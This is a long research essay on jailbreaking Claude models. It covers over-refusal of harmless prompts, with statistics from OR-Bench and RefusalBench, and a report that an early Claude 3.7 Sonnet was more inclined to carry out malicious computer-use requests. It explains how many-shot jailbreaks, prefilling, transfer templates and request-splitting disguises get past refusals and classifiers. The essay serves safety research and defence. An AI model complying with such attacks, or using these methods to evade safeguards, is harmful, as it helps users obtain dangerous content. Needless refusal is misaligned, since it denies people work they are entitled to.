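Most of the attacks described so far use fairly short prompts, but a many-shot attack depends on length. It fills a prompt with examples, sometimes hundreds, of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and puts the attacker's real request at the end.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word on the list. Given an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, a model may likewise continue the pattern. Safety training works against this, but enough examples can outweigh it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that text marked as the assistant's in a model's training usually shows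 the assistant behaving well; the attack inserts fake text marked the same way.

A many-shot attack requires a long context window and an interface that accepts a made-up conversation history. The Claude API offers both, while chat sites such as Claude.ai don't let users insert a made-up history. Claude 2.1 and all three Claude 3 models accept 200,000 tokens, so attackers have the same amount of room with either generation.

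### What Anthropic found on Claude 2.0

The first evidence comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and the small open model Mistral 7B. Many of the researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, but it chooses which products to examine. The paper came out in April 2024, a month after Claude 3, but reports no results for any Claude 3 model or Claude 2.1. The version presented at NeurIPS later that year covers the same five models.

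Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier* named the newest Claude model in its headline, but the experiments it covered used Claude 2.0.

For the main test, Anil and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write four categories of questions that break the usage policies of large AI companies. The percentages are consistent with 256 questions per category. The last column is a plain average of the other four.

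| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
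| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 59.2% |

A test that stopped at eight examples would have made Claude 2.0 look almost immune to the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens long.

The judge was Claude 2.0, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies, and the near-zero rates in the top rows suggest that it rarely labels a plain refusal as a harmful answer. With 256 questions, each percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The researchers published no error bars, and they kept their code and data private, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment.

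Some behaviours took far fewer examples to elicit. After about eight examples, Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time when they asked innocent questions. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes, all five models gave the undesirable answer almost every time once the prompt held about 128 examples. An attack success rate for many-shot jailbreaking therefore means little without the type of request and the number of examples.

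A second group within the same team used separate code to repeat the attack on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0, and combining the examples with prompts from other attacks raised this to about 40%. PAIR, the best of the attacks that Mazeika and colleagues had tried on those requests, reached 2%. GPT-4 judged the replies. When its labels differed from HarmBench's own, GPT-4 had usually rated the reply harmless, so the different judge probably doesn't explain the gap between 31% and 2%. The team fairly calls this an unofficial attempt at replication, since the people who ran it were also co-authors of the paper.

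Claude 2.0's strong results on HarmBench therefore did not extend to long prompts. Whether the same was true of Claude 2.1 is unknown, and the template attacks showed that Claude 2.0's results can be a poor predictor of Claude 2.1's.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, and P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply. The left-hand side is the average negative log-likelihood of that reply, which is zero when the model is certain to give it and grows as the reply becomes less likely. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how fast the examples take effect, and *K* is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. If *K* is zero, every doubling of *n* divides the negative log-likelihood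 by 2^*α*, and the results form a straight line on a log-log chart. The variable in this power law is the number of examples in a single prompt, whereas in the Best-of-N power law it is the number of tries at a request.

The researchers used this measure because it changes even when the ASR stays at zero. In the table above, the results for one and eight examples look nearly the same, but the harmful reply may have become far more likely by eight examples while still being too unlikely to appear.

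Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable one exact wording is, and a long reply is improbable word for word even when the model is likely to say something equivalent. On the malicious questions, the values were in the hundreds. No single value marks the point where a jailbreak begins, so the formula predicts trends better than success rates.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a post that accompanied the paper, shows that harmless tasks follow a similar curve. The paper also derives a power law from a simplified model, in which one component averages a signal from every example in the prompt. Averaging *n* noisy signals shrinks the variance of the noise in proportion to 1/*n*, so the chance of a successful attack approaches its limit at the same rate. If many-shot attacks and ordinary learning from examples rely on the same mechanism, weakening one may damage the other.

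### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the formula's parameters during Anthropic's usual training, in which a model first imitates good answers and then receives rewards for preferred ones. As training went on, *C* rose and *α* stayed about the same. The model became less likely to give a harmful reply at the outset, but further examples weakened its resistance as fast as before.

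They then trained models against the attack by pairing many-shot prompts of up to ten examples with harmless replies, and tested the models on prompts of up to 30 examples. Again *C* rose and *α* barely moved. The same happened when they included such prompts in the reward stage of training for a smaller version of Claude 2.0. On this evidence, safety training increases the number of examples the attack needs but doesn't stop it.

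To see what that predicts for a model trained to refuse less, set *K* to zero and solve for the number of examples that brings the negative log-likelihood down to some level *L*:

*n* = (*C* / *L*)^(1/*α*)

All the numbers in the next table are invented. An attack counts as successful when *L* reaches 1, where the harmful reply has a probability of about 37%.

| Invented model | *C* | *α* | Examples needed |
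|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Loosened | 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Strict, learns faster from examples | 8 | 0.6 | 32 |
| Loosened, learns faster from examples | 4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Stricter still, learns faster from examples | 12 | 0.6 | 63 |

Halving *C* cuts the number of examples from 64 to 16. A modest loosening could therefore make the attack much cheaper.

The loosening could also be nearly invisible in ordinary tests. If *C* is roughly the value for a request with no attack attached, the strict model (*C* = 8) would answer such a request about 0.03% of the time, and the loosened one (*C* = 4) about 1.8% of the time. The loosened model would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 159 of HarmBench's standard test requests. Claude 2.1 and Opus both refused all 159, which is only weak evidence that their starting levels were close.

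The prediction holds only if the drop in refusals extended to harmful requests, because each kind of reply has its own *C*. If the model only got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, *C* for harmful replies would stay the same, and an attacker would need as many examples as before. A lower refusal threshold would reduce *C* for those replies. The prediction also assumes that the result from Anil and colleagues holds in reverse, since they measured the effect of adding safety training, not of training a finished model to refuse less.

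### Larger models

Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 models of several sizes and found that larger ones tended to need fewer examples, because their *α* was higher. If that holds for the next generation, Opus could be easier to attack this way than a weaker model with the same refusal training. In the invented table, raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the number of examples needed, with the starting level unchanged. *C* would have to rise from 8 to about 12 to cancel the effect.

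The link between size and *α* is not settled, though. In an appendix, the same researchers fit a more elaborate formula to an older family of models:

nll(*n*, *N*) = *C*ₙ(1 + *n*/*n*꜀)^(−*α*ₙ) + *C*_N(1 + *N*/*N*꜀)^(−*α*_N)

*N* is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Size appears only in the second term, so a larger model starts from a lower level but learns from examples at the same rate as a small one. The formula fit well on a set of factual questions and a set of school mathematics problems but failed on the psychopathy questions. Model size is a reason to expect a difference, but the difference can't be estimated this way without published sizes for the Claude models.

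### Defences and their cost

Anil and colleagues tried two defences that change the prompt without changing the model. With 205 examples and no defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Claude 2.0. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the attacker's prompt lowered the rate only to 54%. Surrounding the prompt with a written warning that it might be a trick lowered the rate to 2%.

According to the paper's main text, the questions behind these percentages come from the deception category, but according to an appendix, they come from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is close to the 59% average in the table above and well below the 73% for deception.

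The researchers left the warning's effect on ordinary use to future work. The warning may make the model refuse more harmless requests, since it reminds the model that it is free to refuse. Even the milder system prompt in the OR-Bench study made Opus refuse more harmless prompts. The cautionary instructions that Anthropic's automated checks add could have much the same effect as the warning, so a many-shot test through Anthropic's interface would measure the model and those checks together.

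Ackerman and Panickssery tested defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They removed the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. They also trained the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after 48 examples in the prompt (28 for the third set).

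| Requests | No defence | Markers removed | Extra training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The extra training flattened the slope, which Anil and colleagues had not managed to do, and on three of the four sets additional examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to including attacks with substitute markers in the training. They suspect that removing the markers worked so well partly because a model this small has trouble reading unfamiliar ones. Changing the markers did not protect Claude 2.0 and, if anything, seemed to help the attacker, so this defence may be much less effective on a large model.

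The trained model still handled ordinary use fairly well. On 200 of OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts, it refused significantly less often than the original, and it still refused toxic prompts. It learned from harmless examples as well as before, and its score on a test of conversation fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. Its manner did change, however, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies in ordinary chats, it preferred the original 53% of the time and the trained model 22%.

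This result is directly relevant to Claude 3 because the same training reduced over-refusal and increased resistance to a jailbreak. A developer can evidently improve both at once, at least for this attack and this model. The experiment does not show whether Anthropic did so in 2024.

The main limitation of Ackerman and Panickssery's study is prompt length, because Llama 3.1 8B, as they used it, accepts only 8,192 tokens. On the one set where a slope remained, they project that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times their model's limit but less than a sixth of Claude's context window. Panickssery is also one of the *Many-shot Jailbreaking* researchers, so the study is not fully independent.

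*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the attack as learning that happens while the model reads the prompt, and proposes a defence that uses a single example. Anil and colleagues had tried 20 refusals, which barely helped.

### The missing comparison

No published many-shot test appears to compare Claude 2.1 and a Claude 3 model side by side. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested other attacks on both generations, and *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* compared three recent models. In that study, one family of attacks, which disguises the text of a request in fixed ways, produced 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5 in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model.

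A many-shot test to fill the gap would include Claude 2.1 and all three Claude 3 models, plus Claude 2.0 so that the results could be compared with Anthropic's. Every model would receive the same requests after the same examples in the same order. The number of examples would rise from zero to several hundred. Anil and colleagues' examples averaged about 340 tokens, so a 200,000-token window has room for nearly 600. The examples should cover many topics, because they found that a broad mixture drew out deceptive answers, while examples about discrimination alone did not.

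The scoring needs as much care as the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend an explicit definition of success, equal numbers of replies per request and a validated judge. In their tests, attacks written in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword search and 2.7% according to a stricter language-model judge. For Claude, researchers would have to check the judge separately on each model, because GPT-4 often misread Claude 2.1's empty outlines. The test should also include long prompts full of harmless examples, since a model that refuses any long prompt would otherwise look resistant.

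About 390 requests per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap such as 46% versus 56%. With 205 examples per prompt, those requests would use about 27 million tokens, which would cost about $410 for Opus at its launch price and $7 for Haiku. Cost is probably not why nobody has published such a test.

The results could also help to separate the explanations. On a chart of ASR against the number of examples, with the examples on a log scale, a lower *C* would shift the whole curve left without changing its shape, while a higher *α* would make it steeper. If Sonnet's curve were Claude 2.1's shifted left, that would point to weaker refusal training, while a steeper curve would suggest that Sonnet learns faster from its prompt. This assumes that a given negative log-likelihood means the same ASR on both models, which only someone with access to the models' probabilities could check.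 Outsiders have neither those probabilities nor Claude 2.1, so for now only Anthropic could run the test.

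## Deciding whether the looser refusals caused the difference

Claude 3 had looser refusals than Claude 2.1 and, on most of the matched tests, weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Opus resisted the transfer attack as well as Claude 2.1 did, but prefilling broke it much faster. Anthropic changed much else in the same release, so the looser refusals may not have caused the weaker resistance.

### What else changed

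| Difference between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 | What Anthropic has disclosed | Can an outside tester hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | It grows from Haiku to Opus; no numbers | Only roughly, by comparing the three Claude 3 models |
| Training data | Claude 3's public web data runs to August 2023 | No |
| Written principles (the constitution) | One new principle, on disability | No |
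| Refusal training | Targeted work on prompts that Claude 2.1 refused | No, and this is the suspected cause |
| Image input and tool use | Claude 3 accepts images and can call outside software | Partly, by sending only text |
| System prompt, prefilling, randomness | Both generations offer all three | Yes |
| Automated checks on prompts | They can add a cautionary instruction or block the reply | No |

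A tester can control little besides what goes into the model. Randomness is the easiest setting to match, and it seems to matter least for refusals. Cui and colleagues ran OR-Bench's hard subset on Haiku at five levels of randomness, and its refusal rate stayed between 95.5% and 96.7%.

Model size is harder to allow for because its effect varies between model families. In the same tests, the largest Llama 2 model refused more harmless prompts than the smallest (96.0% vs. 87.4%), while the larger Llama 3 model refused far fewer than the smaller one (37.7% vs. 69.3%).

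Anthropic wrote in March 2024 that it had added the disability principle to the constitution for Claude 3, but the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* dates the addition to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. This discrepancy shows how little outsiders can establish about what went into each model.

The automated checks are the most difficult confounder for jailbreak research. Anthropic may end the access of users who repeatedly break its rules, which could easily include someone who sends the same harmful request 100 times. Researchers who ran identical attacks a few months apart may have faced different checks.

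### Ranking the five models

The three Claude 3 models offer a rough natural experiment. Anthropic released them within nine days of one another and describes the same training methods and data cutoff for all three, so comparing them removes many of the differences in the table. Opus refused the fewest harmless prompts on OR-Bench, yet it was the hardest of the three to jailbreak with the transfer attack. This is the opposite of what we would expect if looser refusals weakened a model.

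Adding Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives five models, ranked once by how often they refuse prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and once by how often the transfer attack succeeds against them. Tied models each get the average of their ranks.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Rank, most refusals first | Transfer ASR | Rank, most resistant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | 1 | 0% | 1.5 |
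| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.2% | 2 | 98% | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.4% | 3 | 100% | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 4 | 0% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 5 | 96% | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation, the measure behind OR-Bench's 0.89, would be 1 here if models that refused less were always easier to jailbreak, and −1 if they were always harder. With *x* and *y* as the two ranks, both averaging 3,

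*ρ* = Σ(*x* − 3)(*y* − 3) / √[Σ(*x* − 3)² × Σ(*y* − 3)²] = 0.5 / √(10 × 9.5) ≈ 0.05

The two orders are almost unrelated, but with only five models this is very weak evidence that the looser refusals were harmless. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and only a perfect match between the orders would be unlikely enough to pass the usual 5% test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.87 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with a strong link in either direction.

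The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the number of successful attacks. The attack succeeded on 48 requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49 for Haiku and 50 for Sonnet, and those differences determine three of the five ranks. If the attack had succeeded on two more requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation would have been 0.47. Treating the three models as tied gives 0.29.

### Counting the attacker's effort

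The number of tries an attacker needs is a finer measure than whether an attack succeeds within 100 tries. The prefilling attack suits this comparison because it eventually succeeded on every request against all five models, at least according to the GPT-4 judge.

| Model | Requests broken on the first try | Tries needed to break all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 14% | 11 to 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96% | 2 to 10 |
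| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98% | 2 to 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76% | 2 to 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 1 |

The models fall into nearly the same order by the number of tries needed to jailbreak them as by refusals, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation is 0.70 when they are ranked by success on the first try, which separates the three Claude 3 models. The judge's errors on Claude 2.1 can't explain this, since they made that model look weaker than it was. But if refusals and effort were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.89 about one time in ten, and one at least as strong as 0.70 nearly one time in four.

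The choice of refusal test matters as much as the choice of attack. The next table shows the same calculation with Anthropic's two public tests instead of OR-Bench. The single-try transfer results come from the version that splits the template between the system prompt and the user message.

| Refusal test | Transfer, 100 tries | Transfer, 1 try | Prefilling, 1 try |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
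| XSTest | −0.41 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| WildChat, non-toxic | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Someone could cite 0.87 to argue that looser refusals weakened Claude, or −0.41 to argue the opposite. Most of the values are positive, mainly because Claude 2.1 refused a great deal and was hard to break. Without Claude 2.1, the OR-Bench row becomes −0.60, 0.40 and 0.40. The positive pattern therefore comes largely from comparing Claude 2.1 with its successors, which differ from it in all the ways listed at the start of this section.

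Best-of-N reverses the order of two of the models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted it better than Opus did.

### Why looser refusals might weaken a model

The argument for a causal link has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The argument begins with the claim that the same tendency produces both warranted and unwarranted refusals. Research on open models gives this some support. Researchers have found patterns in these models' internal activity, called refusal directions or refusal features, and suppressing them makes a model less likely to refuse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) randomly suppresses such a direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) suppresses two such features in turn and then sends the model unaltered harmful requests. Outsiders can't look for the same patterns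 in Claude because they have no access to its internal activity.

OR-Bench provides the main evidence for the claim that reducing refusals of harmless prompts also reduces refusals of harmful ones. It found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 models. The relationship holds when companies make models stricter as well as when they loosen them. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of the hard harmless prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0%, and Cui and colleagues found the newer version significantly safer. The five Claude models also rank in almost the same order on both kinds of refusal, with a correlation of 0.97. For the transfer attack, however, the correlation across the same models was 0.05.

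The argument also assumes that a model more inclined to answer is easier to jailbreak, and there is less evidence for this. An and colleagues did find a trade-off between false refusals and jailbreak resistance with their PHTest prompts. Cui and colleagues applied published jailbreak defences to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and most of the defences made the models refuse more of both the toxic and the harmless prompts. Putting examples of good behaviour in the prompt had the largest effect on both. The trade-off varied by model. A system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while the same prompt made Mistral Large refuse about 20% more toxic prompts and only 10% more harmless ones. The effect of loosening refusals probably varies between models too.

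The last step in the argument, and the weakest for these two generations, is that Anthropic loosened Claude 3 by lowering its general readiness to refuse. The OR-Bench figures show that this readiness fell, but not that it fell for the requests jailbreakers care about. Most of the toxic prompts that Opus answered were sexual, and it refused all 159 of HarmBench's standard requests when researchers asked directly.

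### Why the link might not exist

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, none of them Claude, and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones (*r* = −0.032). A trade-off would have produced a clearly negative correlation. They conclude that the two failings are effectively independent, which challenges the idea of a shared tendency.

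That conclusion is too strong for their data. Their published OR-Bench results do reproduce the −0.032 correlation, but one model is much of the reason it is so close to zero. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.40. Using ranks for all 21 models, as Cui and colleagues did for their 32, gives about −0.31. Both values suggest a trade-off, though a much weaker one than OR-Bench's 0.89, and with so few models neither is clearly different from zero.

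Noise in the scoring could also hide a relationship, because a correlation looks smaller than it is when one of the two quantities is badly measured. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every reply. The judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (*r* = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356). The study also used harmful prompts without jailbreak attacks, so it is evidence about the shared tendency but not about what happens under attack.

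Individual models give better evidence against the link, because two models can refuse equally few harmless prompts and still differ greatly on harmful ones. GPT-4 Turbo and the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo each refused 12.7% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, but the GPT-3.5 model refused only 62% of its toxic prompts, and the GPT-4 models were much safer.

Stricter refusals didn't always come with better jailbreak resistance in Claude models. Claude 2.0 was strict on direct requests, but a single template still broke it. Opus refused less than Haiku and Sonnet but resisted the transfer attack that broke both.

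The many-shot training experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows that a developer can reduce over-refusal and strengthen a model against an attack at the same time. None of these cases rules out that looser refusals caused the difference between Claude 3 and Claude 2.1, since each involves a different model or a change in more than refusals. They do show that looser refusals need not make a model easier to break, and that the effect depends on how the developer loosens them. There is reason to expect more jailbreaks if Anthropic mainly rewarded Claude 3 for answering, but little reason if it taught the model to recognise innocent requests.

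### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic has described how it loosened refusals in a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. It wrote prompts of varying harmfulness, generated several replies to each, and used classifiers to score them for refusals, policy violations and usefulness. It then trained the model on pairs of replies. If either reply broke the company's policies, the training favored the one that broke them less. If neither did, it favored the more helpful one. On paper, this should make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since the training never rewards it for choosing the more harmful of two replies.

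Anthropic also changed its scoring, because a model can answer a prompt labelled toxic without doing harm. A second model now writes the most helpful replies it can to each prompt. A refusal counts as unnecessary if any of those replies stays within policy, and as appropriate otherwise. The results below are for Anthropic's internal prompts, many of them harmful or borderline, which it assembled separately from the training data.

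| Reply | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Helpful answer | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Policy violation | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Unnecessary refusals fell by 45% and violations tripled, but both violation rates are so low that the rise may be noise. On 1,000 prompts, violations would rise from two to six, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in four.

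Signal detection theory can also separate a change in discrimination from a change in threshold here. This analysis treats prompts that received helpful answers or unnecessary refusals as deserving an answer, and prompts that led to violations or appropriate refusals as deserving a refusal. The older model refused 48.0% of the prompts that deserved an answer, and the newer one refused 26.0%. They refused 99.6% and 98.8% of the prompts that deserved a refusal. Discrimination (*d′*) rose slightly, from about 2.7 to 2.9, while the threshold (*c*) moved substantially towards answering, from −1.3 to −0.8. Most of the measured change was therefore in the threshold, even though the training rules were designed to reward judgement. These estimates are approximate because some violations may have occurred on prompts that had an acceptable answer.

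Anthropic's safety staff noticed the effect in some areas. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more willing than previous models to answer ambiguous questions about children, and Anthropic trained it further until it performed as well as they did. When testers gave the model control of a computer, it was also more inclined to continue with malicious requests and to look for innocent explanations. Anthropic responded with more training and a revised system prompt. A company that finds such side effects can correct them before release, so the finished model may show no loss of resistance even where looser refusals alone would have caused one.

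### Independent audits in 2026

Outside tests of recent models tend to measure refusals or jailbreaks but not both. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, measured jailbreaks. It is the June edition of the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used in earlier sections. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks for 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judge models agreed.

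| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| PAIR | 8.0% | 4.3% (partial run) |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Fixed disguises of the text | 0.2% | 0.04% |

In HarmBench, TAP succeeded on 1.9% of standard requests against Claude 2.1 and PAIR on 2.5%. The higher rates in AI4I's tests may not mean that Claude has become easier to jailbreak since 2023, because HarmBench may have used weaker versions of these attacks and AI4I's requests range more widely, from malware to medical and financial advice. TAP succeeded against Opus 4.8 27.6% of the time on requests about child safety and 7.5% of the time on requests about privacy. Subjects differ so much that the mix of requests alone could account for the gap from Claude 2.1.

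AI4I's figures don't include refusal rates for the two models, so they can't extend the ranking exercise. The closest refusal figures cover other models and only one subject, biology.

### Refusals on biology prompts

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), all at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, gave 19 models from several companies 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in groups of three similar tasks, each involving a different protein. One is an ordinary human protein, one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and one comes from the most tightly controlled organisms or toxins. A model with good judgement should refuse more often as the protein becomes more dangerous.

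| Model | Human protein (benign) | Dangerous pathogen (borderline) | Most tightly controlled (dual-use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than three-quarters of the benign requests, more than twice as many as the version before it. Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination as the refusal rate on the most dangerous requests minus the rate on benign ones, and this difference fell from 0.67 to 0.23. They say the change worsened calibration without improving safety.

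The evidence for a loss is stronger than the evidence that there was no gain. All three versions refused all of the most dangerous requests, so the test couldn't show an improvement. Weidener and colleagues also didn't attack the models, and a stricter Opus 4.7 may be harder to jailbreak on these subjects.

It is also unclear whether the model itself changed. Of 2,223 refusals from Claude models, 2,218 gave safety policy as the reason, which suggests a few standard responses rather than a judgement on each request. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, all of Claude's refusals were blocks by a content filter. Weidener and colleagues conclude that they measured Anthropic's service as a whole. Users who complained about Opus 4.7 had likewise blamed an updated classifier.

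### Classifiers outside the model

Since Claude 3, Anthropic has built much stronger safeguards called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block harmful exchanges, particularly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the original version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% for an unguarded model to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%.

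Suppose the model and the classifiers fail independently. An attack then succeeds only if it gets past both, so

P(success) = P(model answers) × P(classifiers miss it)

Anthropic's figures imply that the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that the model would have answered (4.4 ÷ 86). If a stricter model had answered only 50% of the attacks, the combined success rate would have been about 2.6%. Loosening that model to answer 86% would add 36 points to its own attack success rate but less than 2 points to the combined rate. Anthropic can therefore relax the model's refusals and keep the service nearly as hard to jailbreak, or tighten the classifiers and increase refusals without changing the model. These estimates assume that the classifiers' misses are independent of the model's, which is generous because a disguise that fools the model may also fool the classifiers.

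Some attackers disguised a harmful request by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and others had the model replace dangerous terms with harmless ones in its answer. Anthropic's newer version judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, which more than halved successful attacks by human testers. To save computing, a lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the stronger classifiers. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and during a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

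That rate can be consistent with Opus 4.7's refusal of 76.6% of benign protein-design requests. If one query in 2,000 concerned protein design and the system refused three-quarters of those, the refusals would add less than 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. The average over all users can therefore be low even if the system often refuses a small group whose work resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect.

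The classifiers didn't exist in this form in March 2024, so they can't explain the results for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3. But they make it harder to use later models to test whether looser refusals affect jailbreak resistance. If a tester in 2026 finds that refusals and jailbreaks changed together, or didn't, the reason may be the classifiers rather than how Anthropic trained the model.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

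A clean test would give one base model two kinds of refusal training and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's method for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests a simple way to do this. Researchers would generate a set of prompts, each with a pair of replies, and label every pair twice, once to train a strict model and once to train a loose one. If either reply broke the policy, both labels would mark the less harmful reply as better. If neither did, the loose model's label would mark the more helpful reply as better, and the strict model's label would mark the more cautious one.

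The researchers would then have to confirm that the loose model refuses fewer harmless prompts, as expected. Next, they would attack both models without outside filters, using the same requests, judge and attempt budget. They should also adapt their prompts to each model with equal effort, because results from a fixed template alone are hard to interpret, as with Claude 2.1's 0% under the transfer attack. The attacks should include templates, prefilling, many-shot prompts and random misspellings, since the ranking of Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed between attacks.

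A third model would help separate the two ways of loosening refusals. It would train on the loose labels but with far fewer pairs in which a reply broke the policy, giving it less training in refusing harmful requests. If only this model became easier to jailbreak, the risk would come from a lower threshold rather than from answering more harmless questions.

The researchers would need to train each version several times from different random starting points. Suppose five strict models had attack success rates between 20% and 30%, and five loose ones had rates between 22% and 33%. Testing each model on thousands of requests would measure its rate more precisely, but would not show that the training caused the small difference between the groups.

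Research on defences already uses parts of this design. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tests 200 harmful prompts with six attacks, three of them optimised afresh against each trained model, and also measures how often the model complies with 50 XSTest prompts and 1,000 ordinary instructions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* trains models in three ways on the same data and compares their attack success, general ability and over-refusal. One of the three adds training on replies that begin harmfully, to address the weakness that prefilling exploits. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models on harmful requests that they refuse when asked plainly but answer when the requests are disguised, then checks for excess refusals on XSTest and a second set of prompts. All three papers aim to make models more resistant, whereas the experiment needed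 here would deliberately loosen a model's refusals and measure whether it becomes less resistant.

Outsiders could run this experiment on an open model for a modest cost, but the answer might not apply to Claude, because larger models seem to learn faster from a long prompt of bad examples. Anthropic could get a better answer from its own models. It tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some from partway through training, for dangerous capabilities, and it could run refusal and jailbreak tests on such versions too. To answer the question about Claude 3, it would have to train the base model behind Claude 3 Sonnet or Opus again with the stricter labels.
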